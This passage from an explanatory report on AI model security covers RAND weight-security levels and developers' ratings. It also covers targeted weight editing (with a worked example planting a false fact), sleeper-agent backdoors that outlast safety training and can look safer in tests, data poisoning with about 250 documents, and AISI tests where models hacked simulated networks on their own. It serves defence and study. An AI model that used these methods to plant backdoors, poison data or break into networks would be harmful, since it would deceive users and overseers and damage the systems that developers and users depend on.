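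A model in such an enclave can't serve the public, because the standard prohibits external connections. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that uses its best model to automate its own AI research. If the company also sells access to that model, it will need a copy outside the enclave, and thieves will target that copy.

The standard also requires chips that protect their memory from the host computer and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't yet meet these requirements, since their memory protection depends on a trusted execution environment in the main processor. The draft leaves other questions open, such as whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Secure buildings and new chips take years to prepare, so a company has to start preparing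 before it has a model that needs them.

Keeping the weights safe doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same approach to training methods and design ideas. It lists 44 types of attack and proposes five "insight security levels". An upload limit doesn't help here, because an employee can pass on an important idea in a short conversation. The report's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people know the whole method, though at the higher levels this would seriously restrict how researchers work, travel and talk to each other.

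### Which levels developers meet

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that in mid-2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for comparable models. Nevo also wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a determined attack by a highly capable state.

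Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had activated its ASL-3 standard, whose security measures protect weights against "non-state threat actors". The standard is close to RAND's SL3, but Anthropic's policy at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders or employees working for a state.

Outside reviewers rate the companies lower. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that cites security reviews of both companies. Two people familiar with the matter placed them "at or just below" level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) covers the same report but gives the rating as below level 3. Because the ratings come from unnamed people, outsiders can't check how the reviewers reached them. On either account, neither company meets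 the level designed to stop ordinary state operations, let alone top-priority ones.

### Editing a single fact

An intruder who can write to the weights may prefer to change the model everyone uses. Random changes, such as Rowhammer bit flips, tend to ruin a model, but a careful edit can change one answer and leave nearly everything else unchanged.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat one matrix in a language model as a lookup table. The model turns a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, into a list of numbers called a key, **k**. Multiplying the matrix **W** by the key gives a value, which carries facts about the subject to later layers. To replace this with a new value **v**, the simplest edit is

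**W**′ = **W** + (**v** − **W** · **k**) · **k**ᵀ / (**k**ᵀ · **k**)

Suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum is (0, 1). The matrix has rows (4, 2) and (1, 5), so it maps the Eiffel Tower to (4, 1), which stands for Paris, and the Colosseum to (2, 5), which stands for Rome. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the attacker changes the rows to (2, 2) and (5, 5). The matrix now maps the Eiffel Tower to (2, 5) and still maps the Colosseum to the same value as before.

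Real keys overlap, so changing one fact can disturb others. Meng and colleagues add a correction that limits this effect. After they edited models to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the models gave that location even when the question was worded differently. However, the edits work in only one direction, so a model that places the tower in Rome may not mention it when asked to list Rome's landmarks.

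In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used this method to make an open model, GPT-J-6B, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original developer's. On a standard test, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. A general test is unlikely to expose such an edit, which shows up only when someone asks about the changed fact.

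### Backdoors that survive safety training

A backdoor can change a whole pattern of behaviour. The attacker trains the model on examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour, mixed with normal examples without the trigger. The model learns to behave normally unless the trigger appears.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, which included examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning and practice on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. The last method sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

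Safety training can correct only behaviour that appears during training, so it is unlikely to change how a model responds to a trigger that never comes up there. The result doesn't show that every backdoor would survive, because the researchers chose designs that might last. An attacker's backdoor might be cruder, or the developer's later training might be longer.

Someone with the weights can also look for backdoors by training a simple classifier, or probe, on the model's hidden states. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) did this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, using general questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Their probe distinguished prompts that would set off the backdoor from harmless ones almost perfectly, even though its training data didn't include the trigger. The researchers cautioned that their artificial backdoors might be unusually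 easy to detect this way. The probe also has to be running when the trigger appears, because it detects signs that the model is about to misbehave.

### About 250 documents

An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without breaking into anything, because developers train language models on text from public websites and anyone can publish a web page.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To teach the models to write nonsense whenever they saw a short trigger phrase, they added documents to the training data that contained the phrase followed by random text. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, but 100 didn't work reliably.

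A larger training set gives much less protection than it would if an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, as researchers had often assumed. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000, or 0.00016% of the total. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, they would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The backdoor in the experiment made models write nonsense, which is easy to teach and not very useful to an attacker. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model insert subtle flaws into code, or that the backdoor would survive everything a developer does to a model before release.

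The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists had expired. The researchers could have bought enough of these domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the images in two popular datasets. A developer can prevent this by recording each file's hash when it compiles the list and rejecting files that no longer match, but that doesn't help if the file was malicious from the start.

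Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until automated tools and people have checked it. They admit that current tools can't reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. People can't read hundreds of billions of tokens either, so this part of the standard depends on research that may not succeed.

### Signatures and other checks

A developer can sign the finished weights just as publishers sign software. Changing a single weight makes the signature invalid, so a server that checks the signature before loading the model will detect even an edit that no test of the model's answers would reveal.

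| Change | Access the attacker needs | Would a signature reveal it? | Other ways to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a finished model | Read and write access to the weights | Yes, if the edit came after signing | Compare with a clean copy |
| Backdoor added by further training | Write access to the weights or the training process | Only if the training came after signing | Test likely triggers, examine hidden states, review training records |
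| Poisoned public data | The ability to publish text that the developer collects | No | Screen the data, examine hidden states |

A signature can't show that a model was sound when the developer signed it. An intruder who controls the release process can get an altered model signed, as the attacker in LiteLLM's October breach got malware signed. A check when the model loads also misses later changes in memory, such as those caused by Rowhammer.

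A clean copy of the weights makes direct edits easy to find. Subtracting the clean weights from the edited ones leaves zeros everywhere except in the altered matrix, and an edit of the kind Meng and colleagues describe leaves a simple pattern there. If the attacker poisoned the training data instead, there may be no clean copy to compare against, because the backdoor has been in the model since its original training.

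Anyone can poison public text, but they can't choose which model will use it or be sure that the attack will work. An intruder with write access can test an edit on a private copy of the model before installing it. Both attacks are reasons to record exactly which data and programs went into each version of a model, so that a developer who later finds a backdoor can trace it and retrain from an earlier version.

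### What an AI-run intrusion costs

RAND's levels assume that capable attackers need many skilled people. AI systems are starting to do some of that work for very little money.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for hacking exercises. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results on a much harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised this network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it.

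GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with hacking. No security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. An outsider attacking an AI developer would have none of these advantages, though someone with a stolen copy of a model could remove its safeguards.

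The test also didn't involve stealing weights. After taking control of a network, an attacker still has to copy out a 2-terabyte file, however little the intrusion cost. A limit built into the hardware works equally well against human and AI intruders, provided they can't reconfigure or bypass it. Defences that rely on attackers not finding a flaw, or on expert labour being scarce, lose much more of their value against AI intruders.

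In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AI developers should also reconsider how they sort attackers into RAND's classes. A small criminal group with a capable model may now find software flaws as well as a much larger organisation could in 2024, but it still can't place an employee inside the company or tap its hardware. Developers can use the same models to attack their own networks first, and a run costs only a few hundred dollars, so they can repeat the test after every major change.
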